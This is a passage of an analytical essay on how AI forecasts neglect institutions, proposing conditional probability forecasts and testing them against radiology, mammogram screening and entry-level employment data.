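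*AI 2027* poses a more serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. In its scenario, the decisive events happen inside the company OpenBrain, whose systems do AI research long before most of the economy has reorganised around them. This internal use is still deployment, but hospitals, courts and insurers have no say in it. Slow diffusion would then protect society only if the company's own rules or government supervision had protected it first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. The disagreement is therefore partly about which institutions matter, and studying how slowly doctors adopt software can't settle it.

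Forecasters who emphasise institutions can wrongly treat them as fixed, as Clifford Stoll did when he assumed that the internet would never have a trustworthy way to pay. Kapoor and colleagues criticise this mistake as well as the determinists' expectation that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Someone who predicts that AI will soon cure most diseases can rightly be told that clinical trials take years, but a forecaster should then ask whether regulators could make trials faster. Kapoor and colleagues are less fair in describing the determinists. Their example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who does discuss clinical trials and other human limits on the speed of progress.

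Forecasts can also be deterministic in what they assume about how AI develops. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, find an "implicit technological determinism" in the belief that AI naturally develops towards replacing human labour. They think researchers and investors could put more effort into systems that help people work together, and that economic incentives and the culture of computer science partly explain why they don't. A forecast of mass automation can account for the employers involved and still take this direction of research for granted.

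### What expert surveys ask

How well a survey avoids the biases of individual forecasters depends largely on whom it includes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts for the claim that machines would probably reach human level by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people approached had replied, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who attend a conference on AGI are likely to take AGI seriously already.

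The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better instrument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which set it up in 2025, regularly questions several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, so it can see when they change their minds. In the first waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. This forecast has a number and a date, so anyone will be able to check it. But it leaves out which employers would have to adopt AI for it to come true, and what would happen if professional bodies or unions resisted.

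The wording of questions matters too. The panel estimated what share of its members would eventually choose each of three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) as the closest match to events. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report described as the scenario's probability until the institute corrected it. Someone who feels sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to see it as rapid, would answer 20% for the rapid scenario. In the spring of 2026 the panel revised its forecasts upwards. A higher forecast of use could mean that experts think more highly of the technology, or that they expect organisations to adopt it sooner.

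Ezra Karger and colleagues separated these two possibilities in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (March 2026). They asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters what would happen to the American economy if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. Economists expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, but far less than the explosive growth that some transformationalists predict. Most of the disagreement about economic outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

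This is the best evidence so far on whether experts disagree more about AI's capabilities or about their consequences, and it suggests they disagree more about consequences. It partly supports Fisher and Severini, because people who accept the same assumption about the technology still reach different conclusions. But many of their disagreements are about how fast firms invest or workers find new jobs, which economists can measure as events unfold, so the disagreements need not be philosophical. The result also covers only economic outcomes, and disagreements about the risk of extinction might follow a different pattern.

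The scenarios in that survey vary what AI can do but not how institutions respond. An economist who expects modest growth from very capable AI may be assuming that regulators will be cautious, that managers will be slow, or that some work can't be automated, and readers can't tell which from the growth figure alone.

### Which forecasts earn the charge?

| Forecast | Effect and date | Who must fund or deploy it | Who could stop it | What happens if they do |
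|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human and machine intelligence merge, mid-2040s | No answer | Nobody | No answer |
| Suleyman | Runaway growth that is very hard to control, soon | Firms and states with strong incentives | Governments and companies, together | Perhaps containment |
| *AI 2027* | Extinction, or great power for a few, around 2030 | Investors, one leading company, two governments | A small committee in 2027 | A safer system and survival |
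| Gradual disempowerment | Lasting loss of human influence, no date | Competing firms and states | States, voters and workers | Rivals gain, unless countries cooperate |
| Normal technology | Transformation over decades | Businesses, professions, public agencies | Regulators and professions, at many points | Effects come later or take another form |
| Expert surveys | Many effects, usually dated | Seldom specified | Seldom specified | Seldom specified |

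Kurzweil leaves institutions out entirely, and so does theahura's argument about jobs. Suleyman leaves them out only where he treats exponential growth as a property of technology. The surveys leave them out because their designers want short questions with clear answers, though the experts may have thought carefully about regulators and employers before settling on a number. The omission still makes the surveys less useful to anyone who has to decide what a regulator should do.

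*AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* both include institutions, but they treat some as strong and others as weak without much evidence. In *AI 2027*, a committee can decide the fate of humanity, but a mass protest can't change a policy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition between firms eventually outweighs voters' influence. Narayanan and Kapoor assume instead that professions and public agencies will mostly keep their power. The history of slow adoption supports that assumption better for hospitals than for a laboratory that automates its own research.

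None of these is a full conditional forecast. *AI 2027* has two endings but no probability for either, and Karger and colleagues make their forecasts conditional only on the technology. A forecaster could go further by estimating how likely AI companies are to automate most of their research by 2030 if the American government requires a licence for the largest training runs, and how likely they are to do so if it does not.

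## How can a forecaster trace the institutions behind a technology?

To write a conditional forecast, a forecaster has to know which institutions matter and what each might do. Social scientists have studied this since computers entered offices, though mostly to explain past outcomes. A forecaster can borrow many of their questions, but has to answer them in advance and assign probabilities to the answers.

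### A computer and everything it depends on

In the early 1980s, most predictions about computers in organisations started from the machine's price, its speed and the information it could process. In *The Web of Computing*, Kling and Scacchi (1982) called this a "discrete-entity" model, having earlier called it the tool model. Analysts who use it treat the computer as a stand-alone tool and infer its social effects directly from its technical properties, assuming, for example, that faster data means faster and better decisions. Critics of computers often reasoned the same way. One analyst would predict that computers would help managers sift through mounds of data and another that computers would bury managers in it, but neither looked at how managers worked.

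The computer scientists Kling and Scacchi proposed a "web" model instead, in which a computer system includes the staff, suppliers, departments and past decisions that it depends on. They illustrated the difference with the example of a new freeway from a city through its suburbs to a country resort. An analyst who assumes a fixed number of trips will predict less traffic on the old roads, while one who has looked at earlier freeways will consider that a faster road may tempt people to travel more, leaving rush hour about as slow as before. The second analyst might also ask whose land the road crosses and who wanted it built.

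The article's longest example is Audiola, a 500-employee maker of audio equipment that Kling and Scacchi based on several real firms combined. In 1975 Audiola installed a program called TRACKER to manage its 12,000 parts. Within a year the accuracy of its inventory records rose from 80% to 94%, the value of its stock fell by a fifth, and the program had paid for itself. Anyone forecasting from those results would have expected further gains.

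By 1979 TRACKER was in trouble. Staff who understood it had used their experience to get better jobs elsewhere. Replacements were hard to find because Audiola had rewritten the program in a language used only by one minor computer manufacturer, and Audiola's salary scale kept it from paying programmers the market rate. The number of parts had doubled. The firm's only computer was overloaded, and analyses that engineers sold to outside customers took priority. Overworked purchasing staff stopped updating delivery times, and the people who ran the production line went back to scheduling by hand.

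A forecaster in 1975 could hardly have foreseen all this, but could have asked who would maintain the program and what those people could earn elsewhere. To find the people who matter, Kling and Scacchi suggest imagining that a report from the system arrives three days late and full of errors, then asking who would have to meet to fix it. At Audiola, the meeting might have included purchasing, receiving, the stockroom, the clerks who typed in the data, a programmer and a computer operator.

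Kling and Scacchi thought that forecasts based on the machine alone tend to overestimate its value and underestimate the time and money it will take. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They chose Audiola's troubles themselves and acknowledged that they used the discrete-entity model mainly as a foil. Their two real cases, a research institute and an insurance company, were both considered successful users of computers, though staff at each put a lot of effort into patching and rearranging their systems. The web model requires far more information than the discrete-entity model, and they admitted that it was cumbersome.

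Kling and two colleagues later turned the idea into an eight-step procedure, published in 2003 and listed in Morrison's *Socio-technical Network Analysis*. The steps include identifying the people who interact with a system, the people it excludes, everyone's incentives, the flow of resources, and the points at which designers could have chosen differently. They produce a good description of a network of institutions but not a forecast, because a researcher can complete all eight without saying which choices people are likely to make.

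### What speeds a technology up and what slows it down

Most of the institutions at Audiola got in the way. The media historian Brian Winston paid equal attention to institutions that help. In *How Does Technological Development And Adoption Occur In The Media?* (2006), he argued that working prototypes often exist long before anyone adopts them, and that adoption comes when a "supervening social necessity" appears, by which he meant a need that arises outside the laboratory.

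Inventors had built electric telegraphs by the time of the Napoleonic Wars, but conservative governments and armies ignored them. The telegraph spread once railways needed instant signals. Radio became useful to navies when they acquired large battleships that fought out of sight of one another. In the 1870s, changes in company law produced the modern corporation and its offices, which soon needed telephones, typewriters and calculators. In all three cases the devices, or something close to them, already existed, and an institution's new need sped up their adoption. A forecaster who looked only at the prototypes would have had no reason to expect the telephone to spread in the late 1870s in particular.

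Winston's other idea was the "suppression of radical potential", by which he meant that a society adopts a new medium only to the extent that it can contain the disruption, especially to existing businesses. He called this the price of diffusion. As evidence, he pointed out that large communications companies seldom disappear entirely. One of his examples was Western Union, the world's largest corporation in the 1870s, which now occupies a profitable niche. That example is rather weak, since a company that shrank so much did little to suppress the disruption.

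The two ideas are more useful to a forecaster when put as questions about who needs the technology now and who would lose by it. *Let Them Eat Laptops* (Winston, 2007) applies similar reasoning to Nicholas Negroponte's plan to give every child in poor countries a laptop costing about $100. Negroponte expected the laptops to remedy failing schools. Winston replied that the plan would also need teachers, classrooms, clean water and peace. He had heard Negroponte tell an audience that even a malnourished child could generate five or six watts by pulling the laptop's cord. Winston thought the project was mainly producing cheaper laptops for Westerners, because Intel had begun to sell a rival. In 2007 it was too soon to know what the children would learn, so Winston had found a gap in Negroponte's reasoning but had not yet shown the forecast was wrong.

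Organisations also adopt technology for reasons that have little to do with its stated purpose. Kling and Scacchi describe a welfare information system in a medium-sized city in the American South. Its developers praised its efficiency, but Kling had found few savings. The system did help the city bargain with federal auditors and obtain more money, and for that purpose having it mattered more than using it. A forecaster who knew only how little the system saved would have expected the city to drop it.

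Winston warned against extending his model beyond media without further research. He thought medical and military technologies might meet weaker resistance and stronger demand. Hospitals and armies are important users of AI, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the balance of demand and resistance Winston found in the history of radio and television applies to AI.

### How AI changes the institutions that use it

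A list of institutions will go out of date if the technology changes them. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi discuss how AI might change institutions. They compare large language models with markets and bureaucracies, and call all three social technologies, meaning systematic ways of organising relations among people, in this case among far more people than anyone could know personally.

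Prices, censuses and language models all work by simplifying. A price reduces everything about how a product was made to one number, a census reduces a person to a few categories, and a language model compresses an enormous body of text. Simplifying always loses information, and the loss can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades of grain let buyers trade without inspecting every load, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed but had trouble explaining how.

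People also react to being measured. China's central government has judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the statistics. Many people expect AI to give such governments much tighter control, and Farrell and Shalizi agree that it might. But if senior officials rely on AI-written reports about their juniors, the juniors have every reason to fill the files with documents that will make the reports flattering. Anyone who predicts that AI will let a ruler see what is happening assumes that officials will keep writing the same documents.

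The effects can also be helpful. The American armed services use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise terms. Language models are very good at translating between these vocabularies, and Farrell and Shalizi expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. However, some differences in vocabulary reflect real differences in how the services operate, and a smooth translation may hide those differences until an operation is under way. Similarly, AI can summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed regulation, but it tends to miss the rare comment that raises a problem nobody had thought of.

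Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future. They concede that a complex description is more likely to be accurate than a simple one, though often much less useful. Their essay raises good questions about feedback but offers no way to weigh the answers. They argue, for example, that any AI descended from today's will still lose information. That may be true, but human officials lose information too, and a forecaster needs to know which loses more.

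### From questions to probabilities

In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) defines determinism as "if x, then y". She thinks it would be no better to say that anything could happen, because some futures are more likely than others. A new technology changes how likely they are. A bridge makes some patterns of life in a city easier and others harder, and chemotherapy improves a patient's chances without guaranteeing recovery. How much the chances change depends on the circumstances, since a bridge between two large cities matters more than a bridge to nowhere.

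The same standard applies to critics of technology. Saying that social media will destroy democracy is as deterministic as saying that it will connect the world. In the interview *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025), boyd said that many of her academic colleagues had accepted the idea of inevitability as fully as the technology industry had.

She does not explain how to arrive at the probabilities. One way is to combine her approach with the questions above, in seven steps. An invented case, in which AI reviews documents for lawsuits without supervision, illustrates the steps. Before a trial, each side usually has to give the other its relevant documents, so lawyers first read through the files to decide which are relevant and which are confidential.

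1. State the effect as something observable, with a date. "AI will transform the law" is too vague. "By the end of 2032, no lawyer checks the AI's decisions on individual documents in most large American lawsuits" is a claim that a survey of law firms could confirm or refute.
2. List who must fund, build, deploy and permit it. Investors and software companies fund and build the system, and law firms deploy it. Courts, professional regulators and the insurers who cover law firms for negligence must permit it, or at least not object.
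3. Trace the money, liability and rules that connect them. A firm that charges by the hour loses income if AI reads the documents in minutes, while its client saves money. If the AI gives a confidential letter to the other side, the client may sue the firm, and the insurer may have to pay.
4. Find out who can refuse or redesign it. A judge can reject the results, and an insurer can exclude them from its cover. A software company can add a screen on which a lawyer must approve each batch.
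5. Look for feedback, including AI's effect on the institutions themselves. If junior lawyers stop reviewing documents, firms may eventually have few people who are able to check the AI. Companies may learn to write emails that it will overlook.
6. Write a conditional forecast, with a probability for each course that institutions might take and a probability of the effect under each course.
7. Name the signs that would change the forecast, such as an appeal court's ruling or a new exclusion in insurers' contracts.

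The second step should include the people who pay for the capability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a sequence in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability makes productivity possible but doesn't guarantee it. Expectations of productivity then affect the next round of finance. Institutions therefore influence what AI can do as well as what people do with it, and a forecaster who treats capability as given is assuming that investors will keep paying for it.

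### A worked example

The sixth step needs a little arithmetic:

P(E) = P(C) × Σ P(s|C) × P(E|C,s)

E is the effect, C is the capability, and s is a course that institutions might take. The vertical bar means "given", so P(s|C) is the probability that institutions take a particular course if AI has the capability, and P(E|C,s) is the probability of the effect if AI has the capability and institutions take that course. The forecaster multiplies these two probabilities for each course, and Σ means adding up the results. The courses must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 1. Courts might accept unsupervised review while insurers refuse to cover it, so the forecaster needs a rule for such cases, such as classifying them by the stricter of the two.

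Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that by 2032 AI will review documents at least as accurately as lawyers. This number and those in the table are invented.

| Course taken by courts and insurers | Probability of the course | Probability of the effect under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unsupervised review | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Require a lawyer to sign off | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Restrict it | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
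| Total | 1 | | 0.325 |

Multiplying 0.325 by 0.9 gives the effect a probability of about 0.29. A forecaster who took acceptance for granted would have multiplied 0.9 by 0.8 and got 0.72. The two forecasters have the same opinion of the technology, and their estimates differ only because they make different assumptions about courts and insurers.

In the middle row, 0.3 is the chance that the required lawyer's signature becomes a formality in most large cases. Lawyers might sign for thousands of documents at a time without opening any, and this would count as unsupervised review, which was defined as no lawyer checking individual documents. Judges in Kentucky had to consider risk scores but soon returned to their old habits, so a forecaster has some reason to doubt that people will follow a rule as intended.

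The calculation also shows which information would be worth having. If the forecaster became certain that AI would be accurate enough, the answer would rise only from 0.29 to about 0.33. If 0.2 of the probability moved from restriction to acceptance, it would rise to about 0.43. In this example, interviewing judges and insurers would be more useful than running another test of the software, although excellent test results might also make judges more willing to accept unsupervised review.

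Leaving institutions out can also make a forecast too low, because institutions can make an effect more likely than the technology's merits alone would suggest. Suppose insurers found that tired lawyers made more mistakes than the AI and began to charge firms more for reviewing documents by hand. The probability of the effect might then be 0.95, and the forecast would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the forecaster who simply assumed acceptance.

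The formula assumes that the effect can't happen without the capability, which is often doubtful. The welfare system described above was useful to its city even though it did not do what its developers said. Law firms might also adopt unsupervised review before it was accurate enough, because it was cheap and clients couldn't tell the difference. If that had a probability of 0.2, the forecaster would add 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, to the answer. The correction is small only because the capability was so likely.

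### Two ways to go wrong

Splitting a forecast into many stages can make the estimate too low. Suppose a forecaster decides that courts, regulators, insurers, law firms and clients must each accept a practice, and gives each a probability of 0.7. Multiplying the five gives 0.17. But these bodies watch one another, so once the courts have accepted the practice, each of the others might accept it with a probability of 0.9, which would give 0.46. The error can grow as the list of institutions gets longer, so a method based on looking for institutions will make it more likely.

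Excessive caution at each stage has a similar effect. People are often reluctant to call anything 99% likely, but ten stages at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, while ten at 99% give 90%. A long chain of stages may also leave out other routes to the same result. For instance, a large company could have its own staff run the AI, so the law firm would never have to decide.

A forecaster can group institutions that tend to act together, as the example does with courts and insurers, and make each probability conditional on the stages before it. The forecaster can also estimate the answer by a different method, perhaps from how long earlier kinds of legal software took to become standard. If that estimate is 0.7 and the calculation gives 0.29, one of them is probably wrong, quite possibly the calculation.

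The other danger is that an analyst can find an institutional reason for any result. If unsupervised review becomes standard, the analyst can say that clients demanded lower bills, and if it doesn't, that lawyers protected their fees. Winston had this problem with what he called spin-offs. These are uses of a technology that look like unforeseen consequences, which would count against his theory that social needs drive adoption. He replied that anyone who sees them that way has failed to identify the right need. Video games, on his account, met a general need for games that is thousands of years old. A need that old can't explain why video games appeared when they did, and it could be used to explain any other toy just as well.

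Writing the numbers down in advance partly protects a forecaster. boyd asks why nobody has built ways to check whether AI is disrupting an industry when so many people predict that it will. Others can at least check a forecast that gives a date, an observable effect and a list of signs. One result is weak evidence, because an event with a probability of 0.29 should happen fairly often. But a forecaster who gives that probability to a hundred events can see whether about 29 of them happen.

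Each row of the table is easier to test than the total. In the example, the forecaster gave the effect only a 5% chance if courts and insurers restricted unsupervised review. If courts and insurers do restrict it and most large cases use it anyway, the forecaster has probably overestimated their power and should give them less weight in the next forecast about lawyers.

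## How do employers, hospitals and insurers change forecasts about jobs and medicine?

Enough time has passed to compare real forecasts about radiologists and office workers with what happened, which nobody can do with an invented forecast about lawyers.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of AI he had helped develop, would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object.

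Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two need different evidence. The prediction was about what software would be able to do, but the advice also assumed that hospitals would let software read scans, that insurers would pay for it, and that demand for scans would not grow enough to keep radiologists busy anyway. Hinton didn't say who would have to agree to any of this, so his advice rested on a forecast of what the software could do.

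Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists also took little account of how long training takes. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed the advice in 2016, the first missing class would have been the class of 2021, and they would have had fewer new radiologists every year until the software was ready. Hinton added that there were already plenty of radiologists, but the advice was risky even for someone who thought the prediction likely.

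### Who pays, who is liable and who may read a scan

An American hospital needs permission and money from several bodies before it can let software read scans without a doctor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software for a stated purpose, such as marking suspicious areas for a doctor to check. For mammograms (breast X-rays), a 1992 federal law also requires a qualified physician to interpret the images.

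Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, pays for taking an image and for a doctor's interpretation of it. Many radiologists earn more when they interpret more images, work that their employers count in "relative value units". Software that helps them read faster therefore raises their income, at least until insurers cut the fee, but software that reads images without a doctor could eliminate the fee. Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports a similar warning from the breast radiologist Wendie Berg, who noted that breast imagers had recently moved to pay based mainly on these units.

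If a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient can sue, and the radiologist's malpractice insurer may have to pay. If software had read the scan alone, the claim would probably fall on the hospital, the manufacturer or both, and each would want to know its share beforehand. Liability also affects how radiologists use software that only assists them. If a radiologist dismisses a mark the software made and turns out to be wrong, the patient's lawyer can use that as evidence, so it is safer for the radiologist to call the patient back for more tests.

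All of this gave forecasters in 2016 good reason to expect that software would first assist doctors, who would still sign off on the work and collect the fee, though replacement remains possible.

### Mammogram software in the United States and Sweden

Most American breast clinics already had software of that kind. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. After a radiologist has looked at an image, the software marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist looks again. Medicare began to pay extra for its use in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

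*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, a 2015 paper by Constance Lehman and colleagues, compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read using detection software between 2003 and 2009 to about 130,000 that they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinics chose whether to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But 107 of the radiologists read mammograms both ways, and they missed a larger share of cancers when they used the software.

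Medicare paid for use of the software for years before researchers had good evidence on whether patients gained. A forecaster who had read Medicare's list of fees would have expected to find the software nearly everywhere, even though it helped so little that few clinics would otherwise have seemed likely to buy it.

Newer software, which learns from large numbers of past mammograms, does seem to help. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant. A significant reduction would have been valuable evidence, because some of the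 extra cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. The trial does not yet show whether AI helps women live longer.

The trial's interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work. With about 40,000 women in each group, radiologists had made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without. That saving depends on how Sweden organises screening, because two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, software scored each image for risk, then two radiologists read each of the riskiest images and one read each of the rest.

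In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so 40,000 women need about 40,000 readings. If American clinics copied the Swedish procedure, they might find more cancers, but they would need about 46,000 readings, or 16% more. To reduce readings, they would have to let software clear some images that no radiologist had seen. The trial did not test this, and the 1992 law is an obstacle to it. Most radiologists in Sweden earn salaries in a public health service, so they lose little income by reading fewer images.

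### Radiologists ten years later

By 2026 the United States had roughly a tenth more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Demand for scans has risen as the population has aged, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that there are no longer enough radiologists to meet it.

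Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton is less relevant. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts his advice with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists run the scanners, whereas Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images, so the Bay Area could be short of technologists even if software read every scan.

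AI came into radiology as an assistant. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprint from *The New York Times*, describes a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Such savings won't necessarily reduce the number of radiologists if doctors order more scans.

Hinton was also wrong about the technology, or at least about its timing. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed by Issue Number One, compares medical AI to self-driving cars, which at first needed more people than ordinary cars did. He thinks healthcare is much closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are in 2026. If software could not have replaced a radiologist in 2021,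 there was no replacement for the rules on liability and licensing to prevent, so the first five years provide no evidence of how much those rules matter.

The forecast that radiologists would be unnecessary may itself have had a small effect. A physician writing in The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many students did the same, the forecast helped make radiologists scarce. But a few acquaintances are weak evidence, and the profession still grew.

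### A revised forecast for mammograms

Hinton's forecast is more useful when narrowed to a specific question, such as whether, by the end of 2032, most American women who have a screening mammogram will get a result without any radiologist looking at the image. Software will very probably be accurate enough by then, so the table leaves out capability. Its probabilities are rough judgements, and readers who know more about Medicare may want to change them.

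| What American institutions do by 2032 | Probability | Chance that radiologists no longer look at most images | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law lets software read alone, and Medicare pays for it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| The law allows it, but Medicare pays only for a doctor's reading | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The law still requires a doctor | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.13 |

The second row is above zero because hospitals that are short of radiologists might give up the fee to free them for other scans. The third row allows for doctors who sign without looking. A forecaster who assumed legal approval and payment would have said 0.4, about three times the total.

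Sweden needs a separate forecast, and a probability of 0.7 seems reasonable for AI replacing the second reader for most women there by the same date. A doctor would still look at every image, radiologists would lose little income, and a large trial supports the change. In the United States, the signs to watch for are an amendment to the 1992 law, a Medicare payment for readings without a doctor, and a malpractice insurer willing to cover them.

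### Forecasts about office jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within "a decade or two". With the help of machine learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and politics. Many people still quoted the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but as such a forecast it is based only on what computers could do and has a very loose date.

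In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a forecast that is easier to check, warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, cite both to show how far apart the forecasts are.

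Employers have more freedom to adopt AI than hospitals do. Nobody needs a licence to write marketing copy, and an insurer rarely has to approve the writer. Dismissing staff can be expensive, especially under strict labour law, but a firm that stops recruiting graduates usually owes no compensation. A forecaster who considered employers would therefore expect AI to affect people looking for a first job before people who already had one.

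### American payrolls and Danish registers

The largest American dataset shows roughly that pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll company. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, roughly the share of tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time.

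Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

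Employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them; departures did not rise. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, and did not appear in those where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could indicate the kind of work that AI does well. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, but they had fallen back to about their earlier position by November 2022, so the decline since then is more than a return to normal.

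Humlum and Vestergaard could compare employers that had adopted AI with those that had not, which the anonymous ADP records don't allow. In late 2024, they worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including software development, journalism and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024 and compared how adopters and non-adopters had fared since ChatGPT appeared. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had also earned more before chatbots existed. The researchers accounted for that earlier difference by measuring each group's change from its own starting point.

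The researchers found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Employment of young people did not fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to other workplaces. Effects were small even though about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use. Where those employers also supplied a chatbot and training, 28% of workers used one daily. Some workers also had new tasks, such as teachers who now had to look for homework written by AI.

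Three other studies help explain why the American and Danish results differ. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeats the American analysis with records covering nearly all private-sector employees in Finland. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) uses online résumés to compare large firms in the United States and the European Union. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines American unemployment in the summer of 2026.

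| Study | Latest data | Comparison | Result for people early in their careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, United States | 19% shortfall |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots, Denmark | No difference |
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | September 2025 | More and less exposed occupations, Finland | No lasting difference |
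| Bagnoli and colleagues | October 2025 | More and less exposed jobs within large firms | Similar declines in the US and EU |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Recent graduates and two other groups, United States | No significant rise in unemployment |

### Why the results differ

The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to, because young workers also lost ground in several exposed occupations in Denmark. Their share of employment across the Danish occupations studied fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces adopting AI could account for at most 0.14 points, or roughly a quarter. This casts doubt on whether AI caused the decline.

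Labour law is a poor explanation for the difference, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones. Bagnoli and colleagues also found declines of similar size in Europe and the United States once they accounted for firm-wide shocks, although many European countries have stricter rules. Their résumé data cover only large firms, and an average for the European Union can hide differences between member countries. Kauhanen and Rouvinen think "structural and policy factors" probably protected young Finns, but their comparison does not test any particular factor.

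Timing explains only part of the difference between the Danish and American findings. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work unaided, so later records may look different. But much of the gap in the American payroll data had already opened by then, and the Finnish records, which run nine months longer than the Danish ones, show no such gap.

Measurement probably matters more. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than others in the survey. Schools, hospitals and government offices may hire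 differently from the firms that use ADP. But the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which particularly affected this sector.

Hiring practices could still matter. An employer may stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to do their work later, even if its own staff hardly use chatbots yet. If firms that encourage chatbots and firms that don't both cut junior hiring for this reason, the Danish comparison would not show the effect.

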